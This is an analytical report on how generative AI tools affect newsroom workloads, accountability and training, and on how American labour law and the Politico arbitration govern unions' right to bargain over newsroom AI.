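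At NRK, managers added parties and questions to the quiz before the AI tool had saved any time, because they expected it to make the work more efficient. The journalist in charge found that the tool made errors, some serious, and that correcting its suggestions took longer than doing the work without it. He stopped using it and was left with "an insane amount of work". He was the most experienced quiz maker in the study and used AI the least.

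TV2 gave its quiz to a student intern, who understood that the more experienced political journalists had other priorities. She asked the AI tools follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but didn't always do so when it looked right, and the quiz ended up with four or five errors. One AI-generated question contained "working capital", a phrase that opponents of Norway's wealth tax use to argue against it. She didn't recognise the phrase as politically loaded, but an economics journalist who read a draft did.

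These two cases complicate the idea that checking takes little time for people who know the subject. NRK's expert spent a long time on it because he could see what was wrong, while the intern could move faster in part because she didn't recognise the errors. If a newsroom records only the time spent on checking, the figures may therefore look best for the people who miss the most errors.

The tools did save time on simpler work. Dagbladet uses one to draft what it calls quotation stories, which mainly repeat another outlet's reporting. Its AI manager described people writing three of them in an evening while also doing "actually important journalistic work". The Dagbladet journalist in the study agreed that he now had more time for his own projects. This may be partly because a quotation story has one source, which the reporter can keep open next to the draft.

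### Whether the saved time goes to reporting

AP said in 2014 that automation would free its journalists to do more journalism, and publishers now say much the same about generative tools. The claim is true only if the tools save a useful amount of time and managers let journalists spend it on reporting.

The best data on how workers use the time they save comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations, including journalism, in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. About 85% of those who used chatbots said they moved the time they saved to other tasks in their job, but this figure doesn't distinguish between work on an investigation and work on another press release. Neither pay nor recorded hours changed noticeably, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%,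 although official records may miss unpaid overtime.

Journalists saved little time. Waugh (2025), in *Study finds journalists are on AI frontline*, reports their answers from an earlier version of the Danish study. About 67% said the tools saved time, but only a few minutes a day. Five minutes a day is less than half an hour over a working week, which is too little for much investigation. Only 12.6% said chatbots had made their job more satisfying, compared with 30.5% of software developers.

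The Danish survey also found that some chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the tools, such as reviewing AI output. The share was about 17% where the employer promoted chatbots and about 8% where it did not.

The Reuters Institute tested the publishers' claim more directly in its late 2024 survey, which asked journalists in Britain whether they spent too much time on low-level tasks. Ponsford (2025) reports in *Gulf between AI journalism hype and concerns at the coalface revealed* that 59% of daily AI users said they did, compared with 37% of those who never used it. Frequent users were no happier with the time they had for complex and creative work, and those most satisfied with it did not use AI at all.

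This doesn't prove that AI created the drudgery. Journalists answered the survey only once, and those already swamped with routine work had the most reason to try a tool that might help. Neil Thurman, one of the researchers, suggested that "the technology may be adding chores, as well as removing them". Both explanations could easily be true. But if AI had already removed much of its heaviest users' routine work, they should not be the ones complaining about it most.

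The British and Danish surveys are two years old, and the tools have improved a lot since. By October 2026, publishers in four countries were using AI systems to research, write and fact-check, according to the Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*. Savings of a few minutes a day are surely out of date for such newsrooms. It is less clear that journalists in ordinary newsrooms have gained free time. In Cision's early 2026 survey, 49% of journalists named tight resources and growing workloads among their main challenges, up from 29% previously, according to RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* (2026). Abramo reports that the share of journalists who don't use AI fell from a third to a fifth in a year. Staff cuts alone could explain the heavier workloads, so these figures show only that wider use of AI has not been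 enough to offset the added work.

Cleveland.com and its sister paper, the Plain Dealer, offer the best case for the publishers' claim. In January 2026 their editor, Chris Quinn, appointed someone to the new post of "AI rewrite specialist". Reporters send in their notes, the specialist uses a version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article, and both the specialist and the reporter check it. Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) quotes Leila Atassi, the editor who runs the desk, as saying that reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have gained an extra day in the field. One reporter used that day to interview farming families at home in rural Lorain County about a planned land deal.

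That is a manager's account after a few weeks, and some of the extra time comes from employing another person. Still, the mechanism is plausible because Quinn kept the number of stories constant. The same newsroom's earlier AI tools, which searched for story ideas and helped with first drafts, found so many stories that reporters spent more time typing than ever.

Newsquest, a British regional publisher, employs 36 "AI-assisted reporters", up from seven at the end of 2023. They use a tool to rewrite press releases, then check the facts and quotes. Toby Granville, Newsquest's editorial development director, says in Maher's *Newsquest now employing 36 ‘AI-assisted reporters’* that this "frees up the rest of the newsroom" to find original stories. Newsquest's chief executive told Press Gazette that when somebody felled the famous tree at Sycamore Gap in September 2023, the AI-assisted reporter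 at the local Hexham Courant more or less filled the paper for a week while a colleague investigated.

Under this arrangement one journalist gets more time to report because another does almost nothing but routine work. Granville says the AI-assisted reporters chose the job because they prefer it. He also says Newsquest's papers have more space to fill now that they carry fewer advertisements, so some of the extra capacity goes into producing more stories.

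Managers often measure something other than time saved. Christian Broughton, the chief executive of The Independent, said in October 2026 that editors who make full use of its AI tools were "six times more economically productive" than those who don't (Ponsford, 2026, *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis*). This seems to mean the money an editor's output brings in. If so, an editor who publishes many AI summaries of colleagues' articles could score highly while the colleagues who reported the originals scored poorly. The figure doesn't show whether anyone had more time to investigate.

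### Fifty stories a day at Quartz

AI can greatly increase output per person when a publisher wants volume. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found at least 52 articles under one byline on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026, most of them rewritten from other sources. They covered dog breeds for children, the energy sector, AI drug research, share prices and cybersecurity. The reporter probably produced around 20,000 words a day and accounted for nearly all of the site's daily reporting.

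Producing 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves the writer about nine minutes for each, to choose a topic, find the source, prompt the tool, read some 385 words and publish them. If each article needed the 12 minutes of checking from the invented example, checking alone would take more than ten hours. At this pace, hardly anyone could compare 52 articles on unrelated subjects with their sources, let alone phone somebody to ask whether the sources were right. But a person could still look at every article, so the publisher could truthfully say that a human reviews everything.

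Quartz's previous owner dismissed most of the editorial staff, rather than gradually raising their quota, when it sold the site to Redbrick, a Canadian software company, in 2025. Futurism's *The Spanfeller Touch* reported that two people remained. The new owner appears to care more about its newsletters, which seem to contain original journalism, and Quartz has also launched a six-part investigative podcast. If the cheap website helps pay for this work, as one could argue, the benefit goes to people other than the one producing 50 articles a day.

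### Who controls the change

Journalists' professional authority is their recognised power to decide what is news and whether it is reliable enough to publish. It rests on their expertise and ethical standards. A tool that writes plausible articles could weaken that authority by letting other people produce something that looks like journalism.

Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Controlled Change* that journalists in the Netherlands set the terms on which AI enters the newsroom and so keep their authority, increasingly as supervisors of what the software produces. Journalists do this by writing guidelines that they revise as the technology changes, experimenting to see where a tool is useful, and critically assessing what it can't do.

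The evidence comes from 13 interviews, averaging 34 minutes, with people from nine Dutch media organisations. One editor called the newsroom's AI protocol "a living document". Others described evenings spent writing prompts together and a test in which ChatGPT suggested ten articles for the anniversary of the war in Ukraine, of which only some were useful. A technology journalist objected to letting a model summarise a 30-page report, saying "I get paid for thinking and critically reviewing documents".

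Dodds and colleagues conducted these interviews between May and August 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when most newsrooms were still experimenting. Newsrooms can fairly easily control a tool they are only testing. Many interviewees were editors-in-chief, strategy directors or innovation managers. The phrase "controlled change" comes from an editor-in-chief, who was describing a process that editors-in-chief run. Even this editor had limited control, as the newsroom had sent the IT department a wish list of AI tools and hoped the department would pay attention.

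Reisjå and Løvlie challenge the theory of Dodds and colleagues, who hold that generative AI can only complement human expertise. TV2 used it partly as a substitute when it gave the quiz to an intern with little experience of political journalism. The quiz makers at VG and Dagbladet were also new to the task. The Norwegian newsrooms had all the elements of controlled change, including guidelines, training and a rule that a person must approve AI-generated content, but errors still got through.

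VG also reduced its journalists' discretion by telling them to run every new idea through an AI service before discussing it with a colleague. It measured the share of them using AI at the same time, which reached a record 60% during the election, and was aiming for 80%. Journalists can still ignore the tool's answer, but they are no longer free to skip consulting it when they think it is useless for a particular story. A usage target also rewards people for using the tool whether or not it helps.

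British data also suggests that enthusiasm for AI comes from senior staff. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of journalists with the most managerial authority used AI every day, three times the share among those with limited editorial responsibility. Only 44% of all respondents said their main outlet had guidelines on human oversight, and 32% said it offered training in AI.

But managers don't always push for more AI. All four Norwegian newsrooms abandoned plans for AI-powered quizzes because the answers weren't accurate enough and test users showed little interest. In these cases the newsrooms upheld professional standards, as Dodds and colleagues would predict. NRK's quiz maker could also drop a tool that didn't work, which is about as much control as an individual journalist can have. Controlled change therefore reasonably describes how some news organisations behave, but it isn't good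 evidence that ordinary journalists control the change. The NRK journalist could refuse the tool because his employer let him, and without an enforceable right to refuse, an employer can withdraw that permission.

### Who answers for a machine's error

A publisher is normally responsible for what it publishes, so someone defamed by an article can sue the newspaper whether a reporter or an AI model wrote the passage. It is less clear who within the newsroom should take the blame.

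Sorrentino and colleagues use the term "responsibility gap" for harm that cannot be attributed to one person because several people and systems contributed. They argue that AI turns journalists from authors into validators of text, who remain accountable for the result but lose control over how it is produced. They also warn that requiring human review can help the institution shift blame if working conditions make proper review impossible.

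TV2's quiz fits this description well. The tools produced wrong answers, and managers had assigned the quiz to an intern who would have preferred to do the work manually if she had had the time. Although colleagues read the quiz before publication, she told Reisjå and Løvlie that the errors were "on me because I hadn't checked things properly". But an employer that gives a difficult check to a beginner makes errors more likely. Some American union contracts now shield staff from discipline for a chatbot's mistakes, while journalists without such a clause depend on their employer's fairness.

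It can be hard to establish who checked what. The journalist who made Dagbladet's quiz knew that colleagues had reviewed it but not whether they had used AI to do so. If they had, they might have relied on the same model that made the mistakes. Dagbladet had also stopped labelling individual stories made with AI, saying that AI was now used in so many parts of the writing process.

Bylines usually assign responsibility to the reporter. Cleveland.com puts only the reporter's name on an article from its AI rewrite desk, unless the reporter did little more than forward a press release or transcript, in which case it adds the name of a company desk. Naming only the reporter is fair if they supplied the notes and had time to check the article. The model's most common errors are in quotes, according to the newsroom, and the reporter who heard the original words is the best person to notice. At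 Quartz, bylines have no biography or email address, so a reader who spots an error can't easily contact the person named.

### How beginners learn when software writes the routine stories

Junior reporters have traditionally started on press releases, company results and short council stories. The work is dull, but it teaches them to find the main point, get names right and notice when a figure can't be correct. They need the same skills to check a machine-written draft.

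Reisjå and Løvlie call this a Catch-22 because newsrooms need expertise to catch AI's errors, but may stop developing that expertise if they use AI extensively. The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which pointed out that operators lose skills they no longer use but still need when the automatic system fails. TV2's economics journalist could catch the loaded phrase because they knew the tax debate and had time to read the quiz. A newsroom that trains fewer specialists, or gives them more stories to write, will catch fewer such phrases.

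So far this is a prediction. Ten months of interviews can't show that anyone's skills declined, and the TV2 intern had not lost an ability she once had. But Humlum and Vestergaard note that in controlled experiments with other kinds of work, chatbots tend to help less experienced workers most. The intern got to make a prominent piece of election coverage that TV2 might otherwise have given to someone senior, and she probably learned from the colleague who corrected it. The Danish data, which ends in December 2024, also doesn't suggest that employers who adopted chatbots had begun to hire fewer beginners. Early-career employment was falling in the exposed occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

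Quinn, the Cleveland editor, has suggested giving the AI rewrite job to reporters straight out of college, so that they learn what makes a good story. They would see a lot of stories, but they would work from other people's notes. Reporters who have rarely had to ask the questions themselves would find it hard to notice when a colleague had failed to ask an obvious one.

Newsquest's AI-assisted reporters spend half a day a week on training, which covers AI literacy and building new tools. They can move into AI development roles or supervise other AI-assisted reporters in their region. Granville told Maher that they can also go back to traditional reporting and "complete their training", which implies that they don't complete it in the AI-assisted job.

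## The duty to bargain over new technology in American labour law

Some newsroom contracts predate generative tools and don't mention AI, and newly organised newsrooms have no contract. In either case, the union can still use the National Labor Relations Act to demand bargaining over many uses of AI before the employer introduces them.

### What an employer has to negotiate about

Bargaining in good faith means meeting at reasonable times and genuinely trying to reach agreement. Neither side has to make a concession, so a publisher can reject every AI clause a union proposes, as long as it listens, gives reasons and keeps talking. Sending negotiators who have no power to agree to anything can be evidence of bad faith. *Newspaper Guild Members Hold One-Day ULP Strike*, published by the parent union CWA, reports a similar complaint from staff at the Idaho Statesman, who say McClatchy refused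 to bring its decision-makers to the talks or even identify them.

Pay, hours and working conditions are mandatory subjects of bargaining. Either side can raise other matters, called permissive subjects, but the other side can decline to discuss them. A rule that each reporter must check 20 AI summaries a shift is a mandatory subject because it sets their workload, while whether the paper should cover more football is a permissive one.

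The employer must also give the union information it needs to bargain or enforce the contract. In NLRB v. Acme Industrial (1967), a manufacturer was moving machinery out of its plant and wouldn't tell the union why or where the machinery was going. The Supreme Court held that the union was entitled to information probably relevant to its work. A newsroom union can use the same rule to ask which AI tools the publisher has bought and what tasks it plans to give them.

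### The ban on unilateral change

The leading case on changes made without bargaining is NLRB v. Katz (1962). A steel-products company was negotiating with a new union when it changed its sick leave and raised some wages on its own. The Supreme Court held that this broke the law even if the company did not intend to undermine the talks, because a union cannot negotiate properly over something the employer has already decided.

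The ban applies from the moment employees choose a union, so it also protects newsrooms that don't yet have a first contract. During contract talks, the employer can normally impose its final offer only once the two sides are deadlocked on the contract as a whole, not just on AI. As an exception, the Board ruled in 1996 that McClatchy could not use a deadlock to impose a merit-pay scheme at The Sacramento Bee that left raises entirely to managers. A union could argue that an AI clause giving managers unlimited discretion is similar, although pay is much more central to collective bargaining than AI is.

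While a contract is in force, the employer can't change its terms unless the union agrees. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) describes a May 2026 ruling against three Texas orchestras that had changed the pay provisions in their agreement with the musicians' union. The union didn't have to discuss the change. If the contract doesn't cover a mandatory subject, however, the employer only has to bargain and may go ahead after a deadlock. An AI clause therefore gives a union more than a right to bargain, because the union can hold the employer to the clause until the contract expires.

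A change of owner can leave a union without a contract. Under NLRB v. Burns (1972), a buyer that keeps most of the staff must usually bargain with their union but needn't adopt the old contract. Keri Heath, a reporter at the Austin American-Statesman, told the NewsGuild, the main American journalists' union, that Hearst threw out the existing contract when it bought the paper.

The duty to bargain covers only significant changes. In Rust Craft Broadcasting (1976), the Board let a broadcaster replace handwritten time records with time clocks without bargaining, because staff already had to record their hours. A publisher might argue that an AI spellchecker is also a minor change. The union must also act quickly. If it has proper notice of a change and doesn't ask to bargain, it may lose the right to bargain over it, and it has only six months to file a charge.

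### Bargaining over the decision or only its effects

An employer may not have to negotiate over whether to introduce a tool, even when the tool clearly affects jobs. In Fibreboard v. NLRB (1964), a manufacturer replaced its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. The Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained over the decision itself, because it wanted to save on labour costs, which a union can help with, and was not investing capital or changing its basic operation.

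Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit it. He gave investment in labour-saving machinery as an example of a decision "at the core of entrepreneurial control", which an employer could make without bargaining. His opinion wasn't binding, but later courts have relied on it heavily.

In First National Maintenance v. NLRB (1981), a cleaning company had stopped serving a nursing home after a dispute over its fee and dismissed the employees who worked there. The Supreme Court said that an employer must bargain over such a decision only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The benefit did not outweigh the burden in this case, since the union had no control over what the nursing home paid. The court expressly left automation for later cases and has not since settled whether employers must bargain over it.

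The cleaning company still had to bargain over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay, and early enough for the talks to matter. The Board applied the same distinction in April 2026, when it ruled that Forepeak Steel was free to close its business but should have negotiated over the effects on employees (Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026)). In a newsroom, effects bargaining could cover retraining, the order of layoffs and who checks the tool's output, but the union can't use it to insist that the publisher reconsider buying the tool.

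### When the union has already signed the right away

Most American collective agreements contain a management-rights clause, which lists things the employer may do on its own. Publishers will often argue that the clause covers AI. The Board has switched between two tests for deciding whether they are right.

In MV Transportation (2019), the Board adopted the "contract coverage" test, which asks whether the change falls within the ordinary meaning of a clause in the contract. In Endurance Environmental Solutions (December 2024), it went back to requiring a "clear and unmistakable" waiver. Proskauer's *NLRB Returns to Exacting Clear and Unmistakable Waiver Standard* explains that both sides must have specifically and unequivocally agreed to let the employer act alone.

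In Endurance, the company installed security cameras under a clause that let it "implement changes in equipment". According to Vedder Price's *NLRB Weakens Ability of Employers to Rely on Management Rights Clauses*, a judge cleared the company under the contract coverage test, but the Board reversed that decision under the stricter test. A newsroom contract that lets the publisher introduce "new equipment and methods" would probably cover an AI copy editor under the contract coverage test but not under the stricter one, unless the two sides had discussed such software when they agreed to the clause.

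The Board may overturn Endurance. Its General Counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked in a pending case for a return to contract coverage, according to the law firm Benesch. By custom the Board needs three votes to overturn a precedent, and Republicans gained a third seat in August 2026 (Teachout, 2026, *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions*). In September the new majority overturned its first precedent, which concerned workers' outbursts on picket lines and elsewhere (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). Endurance was still the Board's test at that point.

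A union also can't count on its case being decided under the test that applied when it filed its charge. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the Board made Endurance retroactive, and the Board could do the same with a replacement. Employers can also try to avoid the stricter test by appealing any Board order to the federal appeals court in Washington, one of several that have rejected that test, as the Board acknowledged in *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*.

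### How far press freedom protects publishers

Publishers have long argued that labour law interferes with their right to decide what to print. The Associated Press (AP) took that argument to the Supreme Court after dismissing Morris Watson, an editorial employee who was active in the union. In Associated Press v. NLRB (1937), the court held by five votes to four that a publisher has no special immunity from general laws, and AP had to take Watson back. But the majority said AP could still dismiss an editor who didn't follow its editorial policies.

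In Peerless Publications (1987), the publisher of a Pennsylvania newspaper, the Pottstown Mercury, had imposed an ethics code without bargaining. A federal appeals court said that protecting a newspaper's editorial integrity lies at the core of publishing control, and the case returned to the National Labor Relations Board. The Board presumed that rules backed by discipline are mandatory subjects of bargaining. A publisher can overcome that presumption if a rule protects the core purpose of the business, is narrowly written for that purpose and applies only to the employees it needs to cover. Peerless lost because its rules were too broad. Publishers often cite the case in support of a protected core of publishing control, but the exception it gives them is fairly small.

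### An AI copy editor and an AI-written newsletter

Suppose a publisher buys software that corrects copy and writes headlines, then cuts its copy desk from six people to two. The work, the newspaper and the newsroom stay the same, and the publisher wants to save wages, so the case looks much like Fibreboard. The union could offer a smaller cut or different shifts, so there would be something to bargain over. The publisher would reply that the software is the kind of labour-saving machinery Stewart described. But the publisher probably pays for it by subscription, without the investment a new printing press requires, and in that respect buying it is closer to hiring a contractor. The union seems to have the better argument for bargaining over the decision, but it might still lose while the automation question remains open.

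Peerless would help this publisher little, because a plan to replace sub-editors to save money isn't a rule that protects editorial integrity. A narrow rule requiring a senior editor to approve every AI headline before it runs would be more likely to qualify.

A publisher can probably launch an AI-written newsletter about local house sales without bargaining over the decision if none of its journalists has ever covered the subject. Deciding what to publish is close to the core of the business, and nobody loses existing work. But if the publisher tells sub-editors to check the newsletter each morning, it has to bargain over the extra work and over who is blamed for mistakes.

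The answer could change if two reporters used to write the same newsletter, because the publisher would be replacing people who did the same work, as with the copy desk. McClatchy's content scaling agent falls between these cases, since it adds new versions of stories that reporters have already written.

### Charges over AI in newsrooms in 2026

ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, recognised its union in August 2023 and still had no first contract when it introduced an AI policy on 13 March 2026. The union filed a charge on 6 April alleging a unilateral change, and staff went on strike for 24 hours on 8 April. Poynter (2026) reports that management said it had sent the policy's principles to the union's bargaining committee before publication and that "they offered no meaningful edits". Mark Olalde, a reporter on the committee, said the union had no opportunity to change the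 policy or bargain over it.

Much depends on whether ProPublica was still willing to change the text. Showing a union a finished policy isn't bargaining, but a union that passes up a real chance to negotiate weakens its own case. The policy's content also matters. ProPublica won't use AI to generate or manipulate photos, video or audio, according to TheWrap's *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations*. Peerless might protect a narrow integrity rule of that kind. Rules about which tools staff must use would be much harder to defend. The case was still open in July, according to the docket in NLRB's *Pro Publica* (2026).

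The dispute at The New York Times is mainly about access to information. The union for its technology staff filed a charge and two grievances on 21 May, alleging that the company used AI to monitor their performance. According to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026), the Times refused requests for information about its use of AI on 26 March, 22 April and 6 May. The union filed a separate charge for the Times Guild, which represents more than 1,500 editorial, advertising and support staff and was negotiating a new contract. Charges over withheld information may be easier to win than a case like ProPublica's, because the union only has to show that the information is relevant to its work.

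AP's union alleged in April that the news agency had ignored a request to bargain over AI, Poynter reports. On 25 August the union filed a charge alleging refusal to bargain, refusal to provide information and unilateral changes. The charge was still open in October. The docket, in NLRB's *The Associated Press* (2026), lists only those legal categories, so the charge may concern something other than AI. This lack of detail also makes it hard to count the newsroom charges that involve AI.

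Unions at three Hearst papers, in Dallas, Austin and Albany, filed charges in May over contract talks in which AI was one of several issues. The Board approved the withdrawal of the Albany charge on 16 October, according to the NLRB's *Albany Times Union* (2026). The docket does not include a reason for the withdrawal. Unions withdraw charges after a settlement, but also when an investigator tells them they are likely to lose.

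Alleging an unfair labour practice can help a union even before the Board rules. West (2026), in *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*, reports that journalists at four McClatchy papers in Washington state and at the Idaho Statesman held a one-day strike on 26 May over alleged unfair practices, with AI rules among their demands. An employer can permanently replace workers who strike only for better terms, but not if its own unfair labour practice helped cause the strike. The strikers bear the risk that the Board later finds there was no such practice.

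None of these disputes has yet produced a published Board ruling on AI.

### What the Board can order and how long it takes

If a publisher should have bargained over the decision, the Board can order it to withdraw the tool, rehire anyone it dismissed and pay their lost wages. Fibreboard had to restore its maintenance department and reinstate the workers. If the publisher failed to bargain only over effects, it can keep the tool, and the usual remedy is an order to bargain and limited back pay, with a minimum of two weeks in most cases. The Board can't fine the employer or, since H.K. Porter v. NLRB (1970), impose a contract clause that the two sides haven't agreed to.

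The Board has also tried to make employers cover other financial losses, such as the cost of looking for a new job. Two federal appeals courts have rejected this approach and a third has accepted it, according to Taft's *A New NLRB Majority*, so what a dismissed sub-editor can recover may depend on which appeals court hears the case.

New unions are in a weaker position if the employer disputes their election, because the employer can refuse to bargain to get the dispute into court. In February 2026 the Board confirmed that such an employer won't owe staff the pay they might have gained from earlier talks, as Franczek's *NLRB Declines to Expand Remedies in Refusal-to-Bargain Cases* (2026) explains. The publisher therefore loses little by delaying, and may be using its AI tools throughout.

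A regional office investigates each charge, often for several months. If it finds merit and the parties don't settle, the case goes to an administrative law judge and then to the Board in Washington. If the employer won't comply with the Board's order, the Board must ask a federal appeals court to enforce it. The Board first ruled on the Pottstown ethics code in 1977 and issued its final decision ten years later. That case was extreme, but even in two years a publisher may replace the disputed AI tool several times. The agency can ask a court for a temporary injunction, though it seldom does and since 2024 has had to meet a stricter standard.

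Recent politics has added to the delay. Proskauer (2026) reports that the Board went eleven months of 2025 without the three members it needs to decide cases. Under President Trump, the agency has also become far more likely to dismiss charges, according to a report covered in *Dismissals of Unfair Labor Practice Charges Have Surged Under Trump* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). A union can appeal a dismissal within the agency, but it generally can't take the charge to court itself.

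### Newsrooms without a union, and freelancers

An employer whose staff have no union can introduce an AI copy editor without bargaining. The staff can organise afterwards, but the ban on unilateral change protects conditions as they stand when the union comes in, so the employer can normally keep using the tool while the two sides negotiate.

Independent contractors have no right to bargain either, but the Board looks at how people actually work. Someone a publisher calls a freelancer may legally be an employee if they work fixed shifts under an editor's direction. That person still needs a union with majority support before the publisher has to negotiate. Fibreboard can even hurt freelancers, because a staff union can use it to challenge a decision to give freelancers its members' work.

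## Notice and human oversight clauses: the Politico arbitration

American law leaves open whether an employer must bargain over a decision to automate work. A union can settle the question for its own members by negotiating a collective agreement that requires notice and bargaining. Journalists at Politico secured such an agreement in 2024, and in November 2025 an arbitrator found that the company had violated it with two AI products. Wang (2025), writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, described the decision as one of the first on whether journalists can enforce the AI protections they negotiated.

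### The 2024 contract and the two products

The PEN Guild represents journalists at Politico and at its energy and environment title, E&E News. Staff formed the union in 2021 and ratified their first contract in 2024. Under the contract, Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it starts using a new AI tool that would "substantively materially impact job duties" or could result in layoffs (PEN Guild, *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, 2025).

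Another clause, quoted in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*, applies when Politico or its employees use AI to help with "newsgathering". The examples it gives are the "collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". Any such use of AI must comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics "and involve human oversight". MediaPost's *AI Fail* calls the same sentence Politico's AI policy, but the union could take it to arbitration because it was part of the contract.

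Politico first used Live Summaries in August 2024, at the convention where the Democrats nominated Kamala Harris for president. The software turned what speakers said into short posts near the top of the homepage, bypassing the system journalists normally use to edit and publish. Editorial staff heard about it an hour beforehand, according to a report by the journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Techdirt's *Politico’s Rushed Adoption Of Half-Cooked ‘AI’ Continues To Go Terribly*. The software misspelt the name of Harris's mother. Politico used it again on 1 October, for the vice-presidential debate between JD Vance and Tim Walz.

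The second product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, launched in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, an expensive service for policy professionals. When a subscriber entered a topic, the tool used Politico's archive to write a report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to articles by Politico's reporters. No editor saw the report before it reached the subscriber.

### From grievance to award

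The union dates its first grievance to August 2024, before Politico had used the summaries at the debate and seven months before Report-Builder launched, so the complaint must have started with the convention. *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) mentions a further complaint in early 2025.

A union usually has to file a grievance within a few weeks of the event. Its representatives then meet with management, often at two or three levels. Most grievances end there, as this one probably would have if it had concerned a single reporter's overtime. If the meetings fail, the union decides whether to go to arbitration. The two sides pick an arbitrator, often by taking turns striking names from a list, and normally split the fee.

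At the hearing, each side calls witnesses and cross-examines the other's. In a dispute over what a contract means, the union has to prove the breach. The arbitrator looks first at the contract's wording. If that is unclear, the arbitrator considers what the two sides said when they negotiated it and how they have applied it since. The written award usually comes a few months after the hearing. Under Supreme Court decisions from 1960, a court must generally enforce the award even if the judge would have read the contract differently, so the loser is unlikely to win an appeal.

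An employer can normally continue the disputed use of AI while a grievance is pending. Politico ran the debate summaries and launched Report-Builder after the union had begun to complain, and nothing in the grievance process stopped it.

The hearing took place on 11 July 2025. Labour arbitration is private, as Bloomberg Law's *Key principles and strategies to help you prepare* explains, but Nieman Lab obtained the transcript, which records some of Politico's defence in its editors' own words. The arbitrator ruled on 26 November, 15 months after the first grievance. He found that Politico had broken the notice and oversight clauses with both products.

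Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces their full statement, which doesn't discuss any of the findings. The union has quoted a few of the arbitrator's sentences and paraphrased the rest. His conclusions are clear, but accounts of his reasoning therefore come mostly from the union, which won the case.

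### When a tool is new enough to require notice

Politico argued that the notice clause did not cover either product. Workers told Reiber (*AI in Court*, 2025) that the company first called the convention summaries "just transcripts" and said they could not affect reporters' jobs because reporters don't transcribe speeches. Politico also said that Report-Builder didn't replace anyone and was more like a search engine for existing articles. According to Reiber, it argued in both cases that tools from the company's technology and business sides fell outside the journalists' contract.

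The transcript argument is weak because summarising a speech, unlike transcribing it, requires judging which parts are important. Political reporters make that judgement at every convention, so a tool that does this work for them affects their duties even if they keep their jobs.

Report-Builder is harder to decide, since no reporter's workload seems to have changed after it launched. The union argued that the tool's errors harmed the people whose work it cited. Ariel Wittenberg, a Politico reporter who chairs the union, asked the tool about President Biden's oil policies. It wrote a page and a half in which every policy was one of Trump's, and listed real articles by Wittenberg's colleagues as sources. A subscriber who noticed the mistake could easily conclude that the reporters had mixed up the two presidents. Amos Laor, the union's lawyer, argued that journalists need their reputation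 and their readers' trust to do their jobs.

The arbitrator sided with the union on this product too. Another arbitrator could reasonably have held that harm to a reporter's reputation is not a change in "job duties". The union could then have relied on the other half of the clause, which is easier to meet because it requires only that a tool *could* lead to layoffs.

The word "new" is also open to dispute. Politico might have argued that Live Summaries was no longer new by the time of the debate, but the debate came only 43 days after the convention opened, so even notice given on the convention's first day would not have run its full 60 days. The clause would also be worthless if a tool stopped counting as new because the employer had already used it without notice.

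Notice clauses are harder to apply to software updates because a supplier may replace the AI model behind a tool several times a year. If every replacement counts as a new tool, the publisher will always be waiting out a notice period. If none does, a publisher could introduce a tool to check spelling and have it writing articles a year later without telling the union. The Politico clause offers a sensible solution because its notice requirement also depends on whether the tool affects duties. A publisher probably doesn't have to give notice of a better model that does the same task, but it does if the model takes on a new one.

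Politico could have given the union sixty days' notice of the tool it used for the Democratic convention, because it knew the convention's date long in advance. Publishers' best objection to a notice period is that news can develop faster than the period allows, and Joe Biden was still the party's candidate on 20 June 2024, sixty days before the convention. But Politico could have told the union about the tool without knowing who the candidate would be. It had even less excuse with Report-Builder, because Semafor had reported in 2024 that the product was in development, at least two months before its launch in March 2025.

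Notice and bargaining also give a union less than a veto. Politico had promised to negotiate, and it could have launched both products after 60 days of good-faith talks even without an agreement. Reiber calls the union's right "impact bargaining", another name for the effects bargaining that federal law requires. If that description is accurate, the talks might have covered who would check the summaries but not whether to publish them. According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), staff at EdSource, a non-profit outlet that covers education in California, want a stronger contract, under which the newsroom can't use a generative tool unless the union approves it.

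### Whether a machine summary is newsgathering

The oversight clause covers AI that assists in "newsgathering", and Politico's managers reasonably disputed that the word fitted these tools. In ordinary usage, newsgathering is what a reporter does before writing, such as interviewing people and reading documents. A tool that writes up a speech or summarises old articles is used after that work. The examples in the clause all involve handling information, and they don't include writing or publishing.

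Even so, the examples are broad enough to cover both products. Live Summaries wrote down what politicians said in real time, which is "recording" information. Politico's claim that the summaries were just transcripts makes this clearer, because a transcript is a written recording. That argument therefore helped the company under the notice clause but hurt it under the oversight clause. Report-Builder searched the archive and arranged what it found under a headline, which sounds like "collection" and "organization".

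Report-Builder wrote new sentences, and the confusion between the presidents was in those sentences. A search engine would have shown someone looking for oil policy the original articles, which named Trump. Because of this difference, the comparison with a search engine fails. Politico could still have used it to argue that the subscriber was the one doing the research, since the clause covers newsgathering by Politico and its employees and doesn't mention customers.

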